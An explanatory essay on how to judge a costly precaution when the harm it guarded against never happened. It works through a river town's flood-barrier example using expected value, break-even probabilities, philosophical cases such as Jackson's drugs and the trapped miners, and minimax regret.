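# Judging a precaution when the harm it guarded against never happened

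## The problem of judging a precaution after nothing happened

A precaution is a costly action to prevent or reduce a possible harm. Examples include vaccination campaigns, flood defences, product recalls and evacuations. If the harm never happens, the precaution may have prevented it, or there may never have been any harm to prevent. The people who paid then have to judge whether they spent their money well, without seeing what would have happened without the precaution. Economists, epidemiologists, philosophers and political scientists have all faced this problem, and they disagree about how to handle it.

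Suppose engineers in a river town put the chance of a flood in the coming season at 5%, and a flood would do 100 million in damage. The town can rent a barrier for the season for 2 million, and it would stop any flood. The council rents it, and the streets stay dry all season. At the next meeting, some residents ask whether the council wasted 2 million.

The answer seems to depend on whether the river would have flooded the town that season without the barrier, which nobody at the meeting saw. Combining this with whether the council hired the barrier gives four cases.

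| | The river would have flooded the town | The river would not have flooded the town |
|---|---|---|
| **Barrier** | Dry streets, 2 million spent (needed, and it worked) | Dry streets, 2 million spent (never needed) |
| **No barrier** | Flood, 100 million in damage | Dry streets, nothing spent |

The two cells in the top row look the same to the residents, so a town with the barrier can't tell whether it needed one. A town without the barrier finds out by the end of the season, because the two cells in the bottom row look different. A real town would often have more evidence, such as a water mark on the barrier, a gauge upstream or the fate of the next village. This example leaves such evidence out for now, so the residents of the protected town have only the dry streets to go on.

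The counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if the council had taken the other option. Here, that is the season without the barrier, which is missing from the record because the council chose the barrier.

### What "overreaction" can mean

A resident who calls the barrier an overreaction may be complaining about the outcome, meaning that the barrier cost more than the harm that would have occurred without it. That is true if the river was going to stay within its banks, since there would have been no harm to prevent. But if a flood was coming, the complaint is wrong, because the barrier saved the town 98 million after its own cost.

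Or the complaint may be that, on the evidence the council had when it signed the contract, the barrier cost more than the expected harm. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, which here is 5% of 100 million plus 95% of nothing, or 5 million. The barrier cost 2 million, so this complaint fails whether or not the river later flooded.

Someone might accept all of that and still object to the size of the response. Suppose the contractor had also offered a lower barrier for half a million that would stop four floods in five. It would have left an expected harm of 1 million, so its total expected cost was 1.5 million, compared with 2 million for the high barrier. The council paid an extra 1.5 million to reduce expected harm by a further 1 million. It was right to respond, but its response was too big given what it knew beforehand. The response might also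 have been too big given the facts, because the lower barrier might have held back the flood that was on its way.

If the lower barrier is again left out of the example, and the river was never going to rise, the council's decision was an overreaction judged by what would in fact have happened, but not judged by what was known beforehand. These judgments are consistent, and with a 5% chance of flood they will normally differ in this way. A council that hires the barrier for twenty seasons spends 40 million and, on average, avoids one flood and 100 million in damage. In the other nineteen seasons, the barrier costs more than the harm that was coming. Since nobody can tell in advance which season would bring the flood, it is hard to see how the town could hire the barrier for that season alone.

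A precaution can also prevent harm even though it wasn't justified by what was known beforehand. Had the engineers put the chance of a flood at 1%, the expected harm would have been 1 million, and hiring the barrier would have been an overreaction, even if it then held back a flood.

Judging a decision beforehand (*ex ante*, as economists say) means using only the information available when someone made it, even if the judging happens years later. Judging it afterwards (*ex post*) means also using what became known later. Both kinds of judgment can lack relevant facts. The residents are judging afterwards, and they still do not know what the river would have done. The complaint about the outcome depends on that fact, which later evidence may or may not establish.

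Published uses of "overreaction" do not always distinguish these things. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines a policy overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits. It allows both the costs and the benefits to be objective or merely perceived, and concludes that overreaction is both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation. That may be right, but the definition does not specify whether the benefit of a barrier is the flood it stopped or the risk it removed, which is much of what the residents disagree about.

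In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser describe "probability neglect", a failure to distinguish likely harms from unlikely ones when the harm stirs strong emotion. People who do this exaggerate the value of preventive measures. A council that neglected probability would pay 2 million as readily when the chance of harm was one in 2,000, and the expected harm 50,000, as when the chance was one in twenty. An observer could fault the council for this before the season began.

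People may ordinarily judge precautions differently. *If it works we didn't need it* (Kominsky, Reardon and Bonawitz, 2021) suggests that people decide whether a measure is an overreaction by imagining events with it and without it. For example, they find closing a town's indoor dining reasonable if they think the town will otherwise have many Covid-19 cases, and excessive if they expect few cases either way. This looks like the complaint about the outcome, but with a guess in place of the missing fact.

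### Paradoxes of successful prevention

The preparedness paradox is the mistake of concluding that a danger was small because little damage occurred, when preparation was what kept the damage small. The phrase had a different meaning in 1949, when General Omar Bradley used it before a congressional committee for the dilemma between ruinous military spending and an army unfit to fight. The present sense spread during the Covid-19 pandemic. People also apply it to the millennium bug, the date fault in computers that caused little trouble in January 2000 after years of repairs. The mistake can lead to greater damage later. People who live behind a levee may come to think their land is free of floods and build more on it, so the next flood destroys more.

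By definition, the preparedness paradox applies only where preparation limited the harm. If the council defends itself by telling critics that they have fallen for the paradox, it assumes that a flood was coming, which is what the critics doubt. Kominsky and colleagues open their paper with a remark from April 2020 by Anthony Fauci, then a leading US government infectious-disease official: "If it looks like you're overreacting, you're probably doing the right thing." This is reasonable encouragement to act early, but it can't show whether a precaution was needed, because a needless precaution also looks like an overreaction.

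In *The Prophet's Paradox*, a Marginal Revolution blog post excerpted from a 2025 paper on pandemics, the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote of people who warn of danger that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." People blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, but would have given him little credit for steering around it. One of Tabarrok's critics cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as an example of exaggeration. Tabarrok replied that an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was one reason the disaster did not happen.

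Tabarrok concludes that the better officials handle a threat, the more likely the public is to think they overreacted, and the harder it becomes to act next time. The full paper, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance*, therefore attributes poor preparation more to ordinary incentives, such as voters' short-sightedness and officials' fear of blame, than to bad leaders.

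In the flood example, the prophet who comes off best may be the one whom people half believe. If the town builds the lower barrier and some water gets over it, everyone can see that the danger was real and that the barrier helped. Being believed can also protect a false prophet's reputation, for the same reason that it can deny a true prophet credit. Suppose the river was never going to rise, but someone had told the council that a flood was certain that season, rather than 5% likely, unless the town put up a barrier. Ignoring the warning would have exposed it as false by the end of the season, but heeding it would have left the prophet's reputation much as it was. Tabarrok's paradox describes an injustice to people who were right, but it doesn't provide a way to identify them.

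Both paradoxes rest on an older idea, the self-defeating prophecy, in which a belief leads to behaviour that makes the belief untrue. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote of the "suicidal prophecy" in 1936, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes it as the mirror image of the self-fulfilling kind. The town believes that a flood will come, so it puts up a barrier, which prevents the flood. Biggs tests for self-fulfilling prophecies by asking whether a different belief would have changed the result, and the same test works here. The prophecy was self-defeating if the water would have reached the streets had the town felt safe and done nothing; otherwise it was false.

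This test is hard for the people involved to apply. Biggs notes that depositors whose panic ruins a bank do not realise that their own withdrawals caused the collapse. Residents whose barrier kept the river out can make the opposite mistake and decide that the river was never going to rise.

The philosopher Dupuy points out in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* that someone who announces a catastrophe in order to avert it is describing what the future would have been without preventive measures, not strictly predicting the catastrophe. Radio reports of heavy traffic work this way, since they are meant to keep drivers off the roads they describe. If a town builds a barrier and its streets stay dry, the prediction "The river will flood the town" is false, but the warning "The river will flood the town unless we build a barrier" is not.

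In the spring of 2020, the philosopher Maarten Boudry applied the point to Covid-19 in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*. He argued that critics of the British lockdown should compare its costs with the deaths that would have occurred without it, not with the actual toll. When the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson lowered a forecast of British deaths after the lockdown began, sceptics took this as an admission of error. Ferguson answered that the forecast for a country without controls had not changed. The lower forecast took the lockdown into account.

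This means the quiet season neither refutes nor confirms the warning. Dupuy quotes Hans Jonas, a philosopher of technology, who called it the height of injustice to mock alarmists afterwards when things turn out not so bad: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." The sentence is fair, but the word "may" is important because the alarmists may also have been mistaken from the start. Boudry similarly concedes that the predictions of mass death could have come from a faulty assumption or a modelling error. Even if we know to compare what happened with what would have happened without the precaution, we still don't know how much harm there would have been.

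People often call this problem the "prevention paradox", but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced that term in 1981 for measures that do a population much good and each member of it very little. John explains in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* that Rose thought the best way to improve a population's health is often to reduce the small risks of many people rather than the large risks of a few. For example, in the figures Rose used for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest individual risk, at 0.7 per thousand births, but accounted for about half the cases because they had so many of the babies.

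Rose's puzzle is about how a benefit is spread among people. A country can know from its crash records that seat belts save many lives, even though almost every driver who buckles up on a given day gets nothing from it. The residents, however, doubt whether their precaution had any benefit at all. It is understandable that people confuse the two problems, since Rose also remarked that preventive medicine wins few grateful patients because its success is a non-event.

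### Four answers to the residents

One reply to the residents is that the council was right if the barrier was the best bet given what it knew beforehand, whatever the river did later. Another, meant for cases where nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a flood, is that the council should choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between what it yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. A more sceptical reply is that the council may not claim to have prevented a flood until it produces evidence that one was coming. The most hopeful reply is that what would have happened without the barrier can be estimated from gauges, models or towns that didn't have one.

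Some of these replies are compatible, since a council could defend its decision to take a precaution without claiming that it prevented a flood. They differ on what a single quiet season shows, if anything, and on whether anyone can establish what would have happened without the precaution well enough to settle an argument. They also differ on what a longer record can show. Twenty seasons on one river, or one season on twenty rivers, might show whether engineers' 5% estimates can be trusted, even if no single season could.

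The residents' own judgments may also be unreliable. Kominsky and colleagues found that people tended to rate a costly intervention as an overreaction when the bad outcome did not happen, even if the risk had been high.

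## The view that a precaution is right if it was the best bet beforehand

People who call a precaution an overreaction because the harm never came are judging it by something the decision-makers could not have known. The council in the river town had the engineers' estimate, the price of the barrier and a rough idea of what a flood would destroy, but it did not know whether the river would flood. If nobody can base a decision on its outcome, it seems unfair to grade the decision by its outcome. On this view, the outcome may affect how wise the council looks, but it has no bearing on whether the council decided well.

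In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that an old emigrant ship needs an expensive overhaul, talks himself out of his doubts, and collects the insurance when the ship sinks. Clifford then changed the story so that the ship arrives safely, on that voyage and many others. He thought the owner was just as guilty, because "when an action is once done, it is right or wrong for ever." Anyone who agrees that a safe voyage doesn't excuse the owner for skipping the overhaul will find it hard to side with the residents and count a dry season against the people who hired the barrier.

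Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, consider this point elementary. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet." Edwards meant that we should judge a decision by the stakes and the odds.

Ordinary insurance is perhaps the best argument for the view. Few householders whose house didn't burn down this year conclude that they were wrong to buy fire insurance, though they know the policy paid out nothing. The residents don't even know whether their barrier did any good. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, used the insurance comparison to defend the money spent on the millennium bug, arguing that firms that did little and escaped trouble were lucky, like someone without insurance whose house happens not to burn. Guenier ran Taskforce 2000, which had campaigned for the repairs,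 so he was hardly neutral. The comparison is still good, as long as the premium was reasonable for the risk.

### The break-even rule

Whether a premium is reasonable depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, and *C* the cost of a precaution that would certainly stop it. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average, and taking the precaution costs *C* whatever happens. The precaution therefore has the higher expected value when

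*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

The ratio *C*/*L* is the break-even probability, which weather forecasters call the cost-loss ratio. For the town it is 2 million divided by 100 million, or 2%, well below the engineers' 5%. The expected gain from hiring the barrier is the 5 million of expected harm minus the 2 million rent, or 3 million a season.

The council only needs to know whether the chance of a flood is above or below 2%. If the engineers' estimate of 5% could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure is between 2.5% and 10%, and the barrier is worth hiring throughout that range. If half of the engineers said 1% and the other half 9%, and the council trusted both groups equally, it could use the average of 5%.

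Yet in 95 of 100 such seasons no flood would have come anyway, and the residents would be right about the outcome. If the chance of a flood were only just above break-even, they would be right about 98 times in 100. The cheaper a precaution is compared with the loss, the more often a sensible town will pay for one that turns out not to be needed. A long list of unneeded precautions is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment, unless the critic also knows what they cost and what they were meant to prevent.

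Luck can hide the rule's advantage for a long time. With a 5% chance of a flood each season, the chance of twenty seasons without one is about 36%. If that happened, a neighbouring town that faced the same risk and never hired a barrier would be 40 million better off, even though its council had made the worse bet each year.

Expected value also ignores how widely the possible results are spread. A certain loss of 5 million and a 5% chance of losing 100 million have the same expected value, but a town that couldn't afford to rebuild would much rather have the certain loss. Such a town might reasonably hire the barrier even if the chance of a flood were slightly below 2%. Stephenson (2025) therefore derived the variance of the total loss as well as its expected size when analysing repeated decisions of this kind. The philosopher Elinor Mason (2013) similarly suggests in *Objectivism and Prospectivism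 About Rightness* that when a risk falls mostly on one person or group, it may be better to guard against the worst case than to maximise expected value. The best bet may therefore differ from the option with the highest expected value, though the two are the same in the flood example.

### How big the precaution should be

The break-even rule, as stated so far, compares the barrier only with doing nothing. The table adds the contractor's lower barrier, which stops four out of five floods. All figures are in millions.

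| | Cost | Expected flood damage | Expected total | Expected gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No barrier** | 0 | 5 | 5 | – |
| **Lower barrier** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| **Full barrier** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The full barrier can thus be much better than nothing and still be an overreaction, judged by what the council knew beforehand.

To decide how much protection to buy, the council has to apply the break-even rule to each step up in size. Going from no barrier to the lower one costs 0.5 million and saves 100 million in four floods out of five, an average of 80 million per flood, so it breaks even when the chance of a flood is 0.5 divided by 80, or about 0.6%. Going from the lower barrier to the full one costs another 1.5 million and helps only in the one flood in five that the lower barrier would let through. That saves an average of 20 million per flood, so it breaks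 even at 1.5 divided by 20, or 7.5%. The town should therefore hire nothing if the chance of a flood is below about 0.6%, the lower barrier if it is between that and 7.5%, and the full barrier if it is higher. At 5%, the council should have hired the lower barrier. The full barrier would have been right if the engineers had said 8%.

This marginal test is harder to pass than the comparison with doing nothing, which defenders of a large precaution tend to prefer. Guenier asked both whether the risk from the millennium bug justified acting and whether the world needed to spend "quite so much", by then nearly £400 billion. The insurance comparison answers only the first question. Guenier responded to the suggestion that companies had spent too much by saying that it is easy to be wise now and that the fears were real enough before 2000. This is a fair reply to critics who argue from the fact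 that little went wrong, but it does not answer those who think a smaller programme would have looked like the better bet in 1997.

### When the right choice is certain not to be the best one

Many people feel that a decision can't have been right if another option would have turned out better. Philosophers have tested this feeling with cases in which the sensible option is certain to be second best.

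The best-known example is from a 1991 paper by Frank Jackson, which Mason quotes. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Jackson argues that Jill should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the other two would be better.

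Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, assigns illustrative values to a version of the case, with a complete cure worth 100, the safe drug 75 and death minus 100. If each of the risky drugs is as likely to kill as to cure, its expected value is zero, far below the safe drug's 75. With these values, gambling on a risky drug would make sense only if Jill were more than 87.5% sure that it was the cure.

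The miners case has the same structure. Donald Regan published an early version in 1980, and Derek Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988) retold it with trapped miners, rising floodwater and three gates. In Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, but if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water spreads between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns. With even odds, an average of five miners die if the rescuers block a shaft, and one dies if they block neither. So the rescuers should block neither, even though they can be certain that they would block one if they knew where the miners were.

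Parfit used the case to separate two kinds of rightness. An act is objectively right if it is what the agent should do if they knew all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what they should do given what they have reason to believe when they act. Parfit considered objective rightness the ideal of a moral theory but thought it had little practical importance, since nobody can aim at the truth rather than at what they have reason to believe. Subjective rightness is what matters when we decide what to do or whom to blame.

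Parfit rejects one way of combining the two, which is to do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. In the miners case, this would mean blocking one of the shafts, because that has an even chance of being objectively right and blocking neither has no chance. The policy works just as badly for precautions. In the river town, hiring no barrier is most likely to turn out best, because there is a 95% chance that the river will stay within its banks. A council that followed this policy would refuse to hire the full barrier until the chance of a flood passed 50%, whether the flood threatened a car park or the whole town. Kolodny and MacFarlane give the example of a driver at a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best thing to do in light of all the facts, but the driver still ought to slow down. If the only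 hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine at the same odds.

A small change turns the flood example into a miners case. Suppose the half-million barrier prevents four-fifths of the damage in every flood, instead of stopping four floods in five. The expected total is still 1.5 million, so this barrier is still the best bet. But it can't turn out to be the best option. If the river floods, the full barrier would have been better, and if the river doesn't flood, building nothing would have been better. The council is right to choose the half-million barrier even though another option is certain to turn out better.

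Objectivists, who hold that the right act is the one that would in fact have the best results, are not convinced. Mason notes that Feldman, discussing a similar case in 1986, insisted that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would actually be best, and Mason admits that the example alone doesn't refute this. People use "right" in both senses. If Jill later discovers that a patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure, she might say that the right thing would have been to prescribe drug B, and the discovery would help her treat her next patient. John could still say that Jill did the right thing by playing safe. The dispute over precautions is partly about what "right" means, but the residents also want to know whether the council should act differently next year if the evidence is the same.

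The miners case also raises a puzzle about logic. If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A, and if they are in shaft B, we ought to block shaft B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts, yet we ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by denying that *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", is always valid. In *The Case of the Miners* (2013), Andrić offers a less drastic solution, denying that we ought to block shaft A if the miners are there. Blocking it would turn out best, but rescuers who did so blindly and saved all ten would have taken an irresponsible risk, and bystanders should blame them for it. The debate continues in Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026), which starts from Kolodny and MacFarlane's claims that the meaning of "ought" is relative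 to a body of information and that modus ponens fails for it.

A resident could argue similarly: "If the river was going to stay low, the council ought not to have hired the barrier. It was going to stay low. So the council ought not to have hired it." On Andrić's view, the first sentence is false if it is about what the council ought to have done, and true only if it means that saving the money would have been better.

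Kolodny and MacFarlane leave the resident slightly more room to disagree with the council. They object to making "ought" depend entirely on what the person deciding knows, because advice would then make no sense. An adviser who knows that the miners are in shaft A and tells the rescuers "No, you ought to block shaft A" is disagreeing with them, not reporting what their own evidence supports. A resident who knew what the river would have done could perhaps disagree with the council in the same way, but the residents don't know this. The philosopher Alan Hajek points out in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that only the action someone actually takes has any consequences, so to call it objectively right we must compare them with what the other actions would have led to. Calling the barrier objectively wrong is therefore a claim about what would have happened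 if the council had acted differently.

### What the council believed and what its evidence supported

So far the council has believed what its evidence supported, but people's beliefs don't always match their evidence. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman adapted Jackson's case to show this, according to *Living with Uncertainty*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In his version, drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that drug B would be best, and the available evidence favours drug C. Zimmerman says Jill ought to prescribe drug C.

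The same thing could happen in the river town. Suppose the river was going to stay low, a dream had convinced the mayor that a flood was coming, and the engineers' data supported a 5% chance of one. No barrier would be best given the facts, the full barrier given the mayor's belief, and the lower one given the evidence. If belief were the standard, anyone sufficiently frightened would be justified in doing almost anything. Parfit rules this out by defining subjective rightness in terms of what people *ought* to believe, so that unreasonable beliefs can't justify an act. Clifford's shipowner is unjustified for the same reason. He sincerely thought the ship was sound, but he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him."

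Mason uses the standard of a reasonable person, who is good enough at estimating probabilities without being perfectly rational. This seems about right for a town council. But it leaves open which evidence counts, and Zimmerman, whose view depends on the "available" evidence, admits having little to say about what makes evidence available. Suppose an office upstream had a gauge reading that nobody in the town asked for. If the council could have gotten it with one phone call, it probably should have. If getting the evidence would have taken a survey costing 300,000, the council first had to bet on whether the survey was worth the money.

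Zimmerman also holds that whether an act is wrong depends on the evidence, but whether someone is to blame for it depends on what they believed. The residents could therefore conclude that the full barrier was an overreaction given the evidence, without blaming councillors who honestly misread it.

Feldman's more basic complaint is that expected value is harder to work out than actual value. Jill could find the option with the best actual results if she knew everything each option would lead to, but to find the one with the highest expected value, she would need to know every *possible* result of each option, with its value and probability. She also has far more than three options, since doctors in the United States can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs. This may well succeed as an objection to a complete theory of right action. It is a weaker objection to the break-even rule, because a council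 that knows the chance of a flood is clearly above 2% can skip most of the arithmetic. But the council could still overlook an option. If it had never asked about the lower barrier, the full one would have passed the test and the council wouldn't have noticed that it was overpaying.

### Whether a high enough number can justify anything

A sceptical resident may object that this view lets the council justify the barrier too easily. If the break-even probability is 2%, anyone who wants the barrier only has to put the chance of a flood at 3%. The dry season that follows won't refute that figure, so a precaution against any scare can be justified by stating a high enough probability.

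One remedy is to write down the estimate and the reasons for it before the season starts. Baron and Hershey argue that when we don't know what a decision-maker knew, an outcome can tell us something about the quality of the decision, because a bad result is some reason to suspect that the odds were bad. This matters most when decision-makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew. A dated estimate removes much of the guesswork, and it stops a council from claiming, once the bill arrives, that last autumn's estimate of 1% was 5%. It does not stop anyone from exaggerating in the autumn, and officials who know that critics will read the file may even choose a higher figure to be safe. It would take a long series of recorded estimates to catch a habitual exaggerator.

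The better reply is that a stated probability justifies nothing by itself. The sceptic should ask how the engineers arrived at 5%. If the river has flooded the town in five of the last hundred seasons, and nothing important has changed upstream, the number has decent support. If the engineers can't explain it, the council shouldn't have relied on it, whether or not a flood came. The council could be right to act on a well-supported probability without believing that a flood was coming. Clifford, though strict about evidence, accepted that we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak to justify belief.

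The drawback of this reply is that it turns the argument about the river into an argument about the evidence, which most residents can't settle. One competent engineer might use the whole century of records and get 5%, while another might use only the seasons since a new reservoir opened and get 1%. Those figures lie on opposite sides of the break-even point. The behaviour of people with their own money at stake can sometimes help. Guenier notes that before 2000 no insurance company would cover losses from the millennium bug, except on nearly impossible terms. This is some evidence that the risk looked serious at the time, but insurers also avoid risks that are merely hard to price, and Guenier adds that in retrospect they could have made a lot of money by offering cover.

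### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The other objection is to multiplying the probability by the loss, even when the probability is an honest estimate. According to the break-even rule, a precaution is worth buying at any price below *pL*. If *p* is one in a million and *L* is 100 million, that is only 100. But if the disaster would cost 100 trillion, the same chance justifies spending 100 million. If a critic replies that the chance is really one in a billion, a disaster a thousand times worse would still justify spending 100 million. If there is no limit to how bad a loss can be, even a tiny chance seems able to justify spending any amount. The Notre Dame review lists this among three problems that Zimmerman thought an account of the best prospects had to accommodate: some prospects may be so momentous that they overwhelm everything else, however improbable they are.

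The town mostly avoids this problem because a flood can't destroy more than the town is worth. The problem arises with threats to whole countries or to humanity, where the possible loss has no obvious limit.

One could ignore any probability below some cut-off, say one in 10,000, as most people do in some form in daily life, but the result depends on how we divide up the risk. If the flood season lasts a hundred days and the contractor rents the barrier by the hour, the chance that a flood begins in any given hour is about one in 48,000. A council that applied the cut-off to each hour would never rent the barrier, but if it decided once for the whole season, it would see a 5% chance of a flood and rent it. Similarly, the chance of a serious crash on one short trip is below many plausible cut-offs, and a driver who ignored it every time would never wear a seat belt.

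Capping how much any loss can count avoids this problem but creates another. Additional harm above the cap makes no difference, so a measure that would halve the deaths in an enormous catastrophe could count as worthless.

It is also reasonable to demand more evidence as the claimed loss grows. Someone inventing a disaster can make it as large as they like, so a conveniently large loss is a reason to lower the probability. This deals with many invented scares but not with every case, because the probability may not shrink as fast as the claimed loss grows. Sometimes it shouldn't shrink at all. Astronomers can estimate the small chance of a large asteroid impact fairly well, and it would be a mistake to dismiss their figure because the loss would be so great.

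The marginal test helps somewhat, since the money could go to other precautions and each further million spent on the same threat usually removes less risk than the one before. But if the loss is large enough, even a tiny reduction in risk will pass the test, and one threat could still take up the whole budget. None of these limits seems fully satisfactory. Still, the objection is a poor reason to give up the rule for floods, fires and faulty ships, where the losses are limited and the events are common enough for records to support the probabilities.

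In other cases the evidence may not support any particular probability. Mason describes an example by the philosopher Holly Smith in which Harry, a doctor, must choose among three treatments, each of which might cure the patient. At worst, the first would leave the patient without the use of a foot, the second without the use of the left hand, and the third without the use of the right hand. Harry knows none of the probabilities. A colleague tells him that the first treatment is not the best bet. He still can't tell which of the other two is better, and either might leave the patient without the use of a hand, so it may be sensible for him to choose the first anyway. His choice would resemble the one in Jackson's case, except that he would be turning down the best bet instead of the best result. According to a review of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, in Notre Dame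 Philosophical Reviews, a challenge from Smith led Zimmerman to revise the theory significantly. A council with no usable estimate of the flood risk would be in Harry's position, because it would know the possible harms of each choice but not how likely they were.

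## The view that regret should decide when probabilities are unknown

A council without a usable probability can still list what might happen and what each choice would cost. Suppose a fire has burned down the forest upstream, and rain now runs off the hills in ways nobody has measured, so the old flood records no longer apply. A flood would still do 100 million in damage and the barrier would cost 2 million, but the engineers won't say how likely a flood is. When the mayor insists, one guesses 1% and another 30%, and the break-even rule gives opposite answers.

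Many long-range decisions have to be made without known probabilities. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of British homes, which may switch to hydrogen or to electric heat pumps depending on government policy, technology and public attitudes. They see no reasonable way to put probabilities on these futures, yet planners have to decide what to build. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes rules meant to pick an option that does tolerably well in every possible state of the world.

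A planner could instead assume default probabilities, such as equal odds. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that people disagree about which default to use, and that the choice affects the decision.

### How minimax regret works

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The town's regrets in millions, measured against the best option in each state of the world, are as follows.

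| | Regret if the river floods | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Barrier** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **No barrier** | 98 | 0 | 98 |

If the river floods, hiring the barrier is the best option, so it brings no regret. Without the barrier, the town loses 100 million when it could have lost 2 million. If the river stays low, the barrier wastes 2 million. The council should therefore hire it, and can decide this without estimating the chance of a flood.

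This may look like a formula for always playing safe, but a higher price reverses the answer. Suppose the barrier costs 60 million.

| | Regret if the river floods | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Barrier** | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **No barrier** | 40 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

A council that wanted only to limit its worst loss would still hire the barrier, since 60 million is less than 100 million. Under minimax regret it should not hire the barrier, because an unneeded one would waste 60 million, while going without a needed one would cost the town only 40 million more than hiring it. With these two options, the rule favours a fully effective precaution only when it costs less than half as much as the harm.

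Savage thought that minimising the worst loss was untenable. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he imagines someone who suspects that a ladder is defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit, a fall would mean a loss of 10, and using the old ladder safely is worth 1. Someone who cares only about the worst loss will throw the old ladder away, no matter how many tests suggest that it is sound, because any test might be wrong.

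Minimax regret can be used with evidence. Throwing away a sound ladder brings a regret of 2, and climbing a defective one brings a regret of 9. If a test is right nine times in ten, following it has an average regret of at most 0.9, compared with at most 2 for always throwing the ladder away.

The rule can also favour a compromise. Manski shows that a planner who can give some people one treatment and the rest another will divide them between the two under minimax regret. If the town could protect any share of its streets at a proportional price, with the full barrier at 60 million, the rule would lead it to protect 40% of them. Its regret would then be 24 million whether or not the river flooded. Maximising expected value would instead mean protecting all the streets or none, except at the break-even point.

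### Regret as a calculation and as a feeling

None of this requires anyone to feel regret. Regret as an emotion belongs to a separate theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden introduced in 1982 to explain how people actually choose. In the same year, Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* proposed that people who learn that another option would have been better may feel a sense of loss, and may give up some money to avoid it. (In work on repeated decisions, "regret" has yet another meaning, a shortfall added up over many rounds.)

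The difference matters for precautions because the feeling depends on what people find out, and only a council without the barrier is sure to find out whether it chose wrongly. In *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017) found in experiments that most people are averse to regret and that feedback affects how they respond to it. Councillors who dread a visible mistake might therefore hire even the 60 million barrier, although the calculation favours not hiring it.

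Savage disliked the word "regret" and used "loss" for the same quantity, partly because "regret" suggests that the person will eventually learn how large it was. The residents behind the barrier won't learn whether their actual regret was zero or 2 million. The council can, however, calculate the largest possible regret before the season from the list of outcomes, and a dry season does not change that figure.

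This gives the council a defence that holds whether or not the river floods. Savage imagined telling an adviser who preferred another option that the most he could lose by his own choice was small, and that the adviser could check this. The council can similarly tell the residents that it risked wasting 2 million to avoid the risk of wasting 98 million. If the residents accept minimax regret, they can't call the barrier an overreaction given what was known beforehand, though they may still be right that it was one given what would have happened.

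### The chance of harm drops out

One objection to minimax regret is that it ignores how likely each state is. If the barrier cost 30 million, the council should hire it under this rule, because the largest regret is 30 million with the barrier and 70 million without it. The answer would be the same whether a flood were nearly certain or had a one-in-a-million chance.

When the choice is between a fully effective precaution and nothing, minimax regret gives the same answer as the break-even rule with the chance of harm set at one half. This is awkward for people who adopted minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities.

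In the early 1950s, Savage made the point with the example of an even-odds bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. The two possible regrets are equal, so the rule recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to take the bet. Savage expected readers to see at once that betting against obsolescence was the sound choice.

The result also depends heavily on which states are listed. In the example with the 60 million barrier, the council should do nothing under this rule. But if the list also includes a worse flood that would do 130 million in damage, the largest regret from doing nothing rises to 70 million, and the council should hire the barrier. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use such rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Whoever writes the list can determine the result by including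 one extreme case, much as someone could change an expected value calculation by inventing a high probability.

One remedy is to use what is known about the probabilities without assuming more. Manski mentions rules that work with a range of probabilities, and the engineers' guesses of 1% and 30% provide such a range. If the true chance is 1%, the 2 million barrier costs 1 million more than the harm it is expected to prevent. If it is 30%, going without the barrier costs 28 million more on average than hiring it. The largest expected regret is therefore 1 million with the barrier and 28 million without it, so the council should hire it. At a price of 40 million it should not, because the barrier would cost more than the expected harm at every probability in the range.

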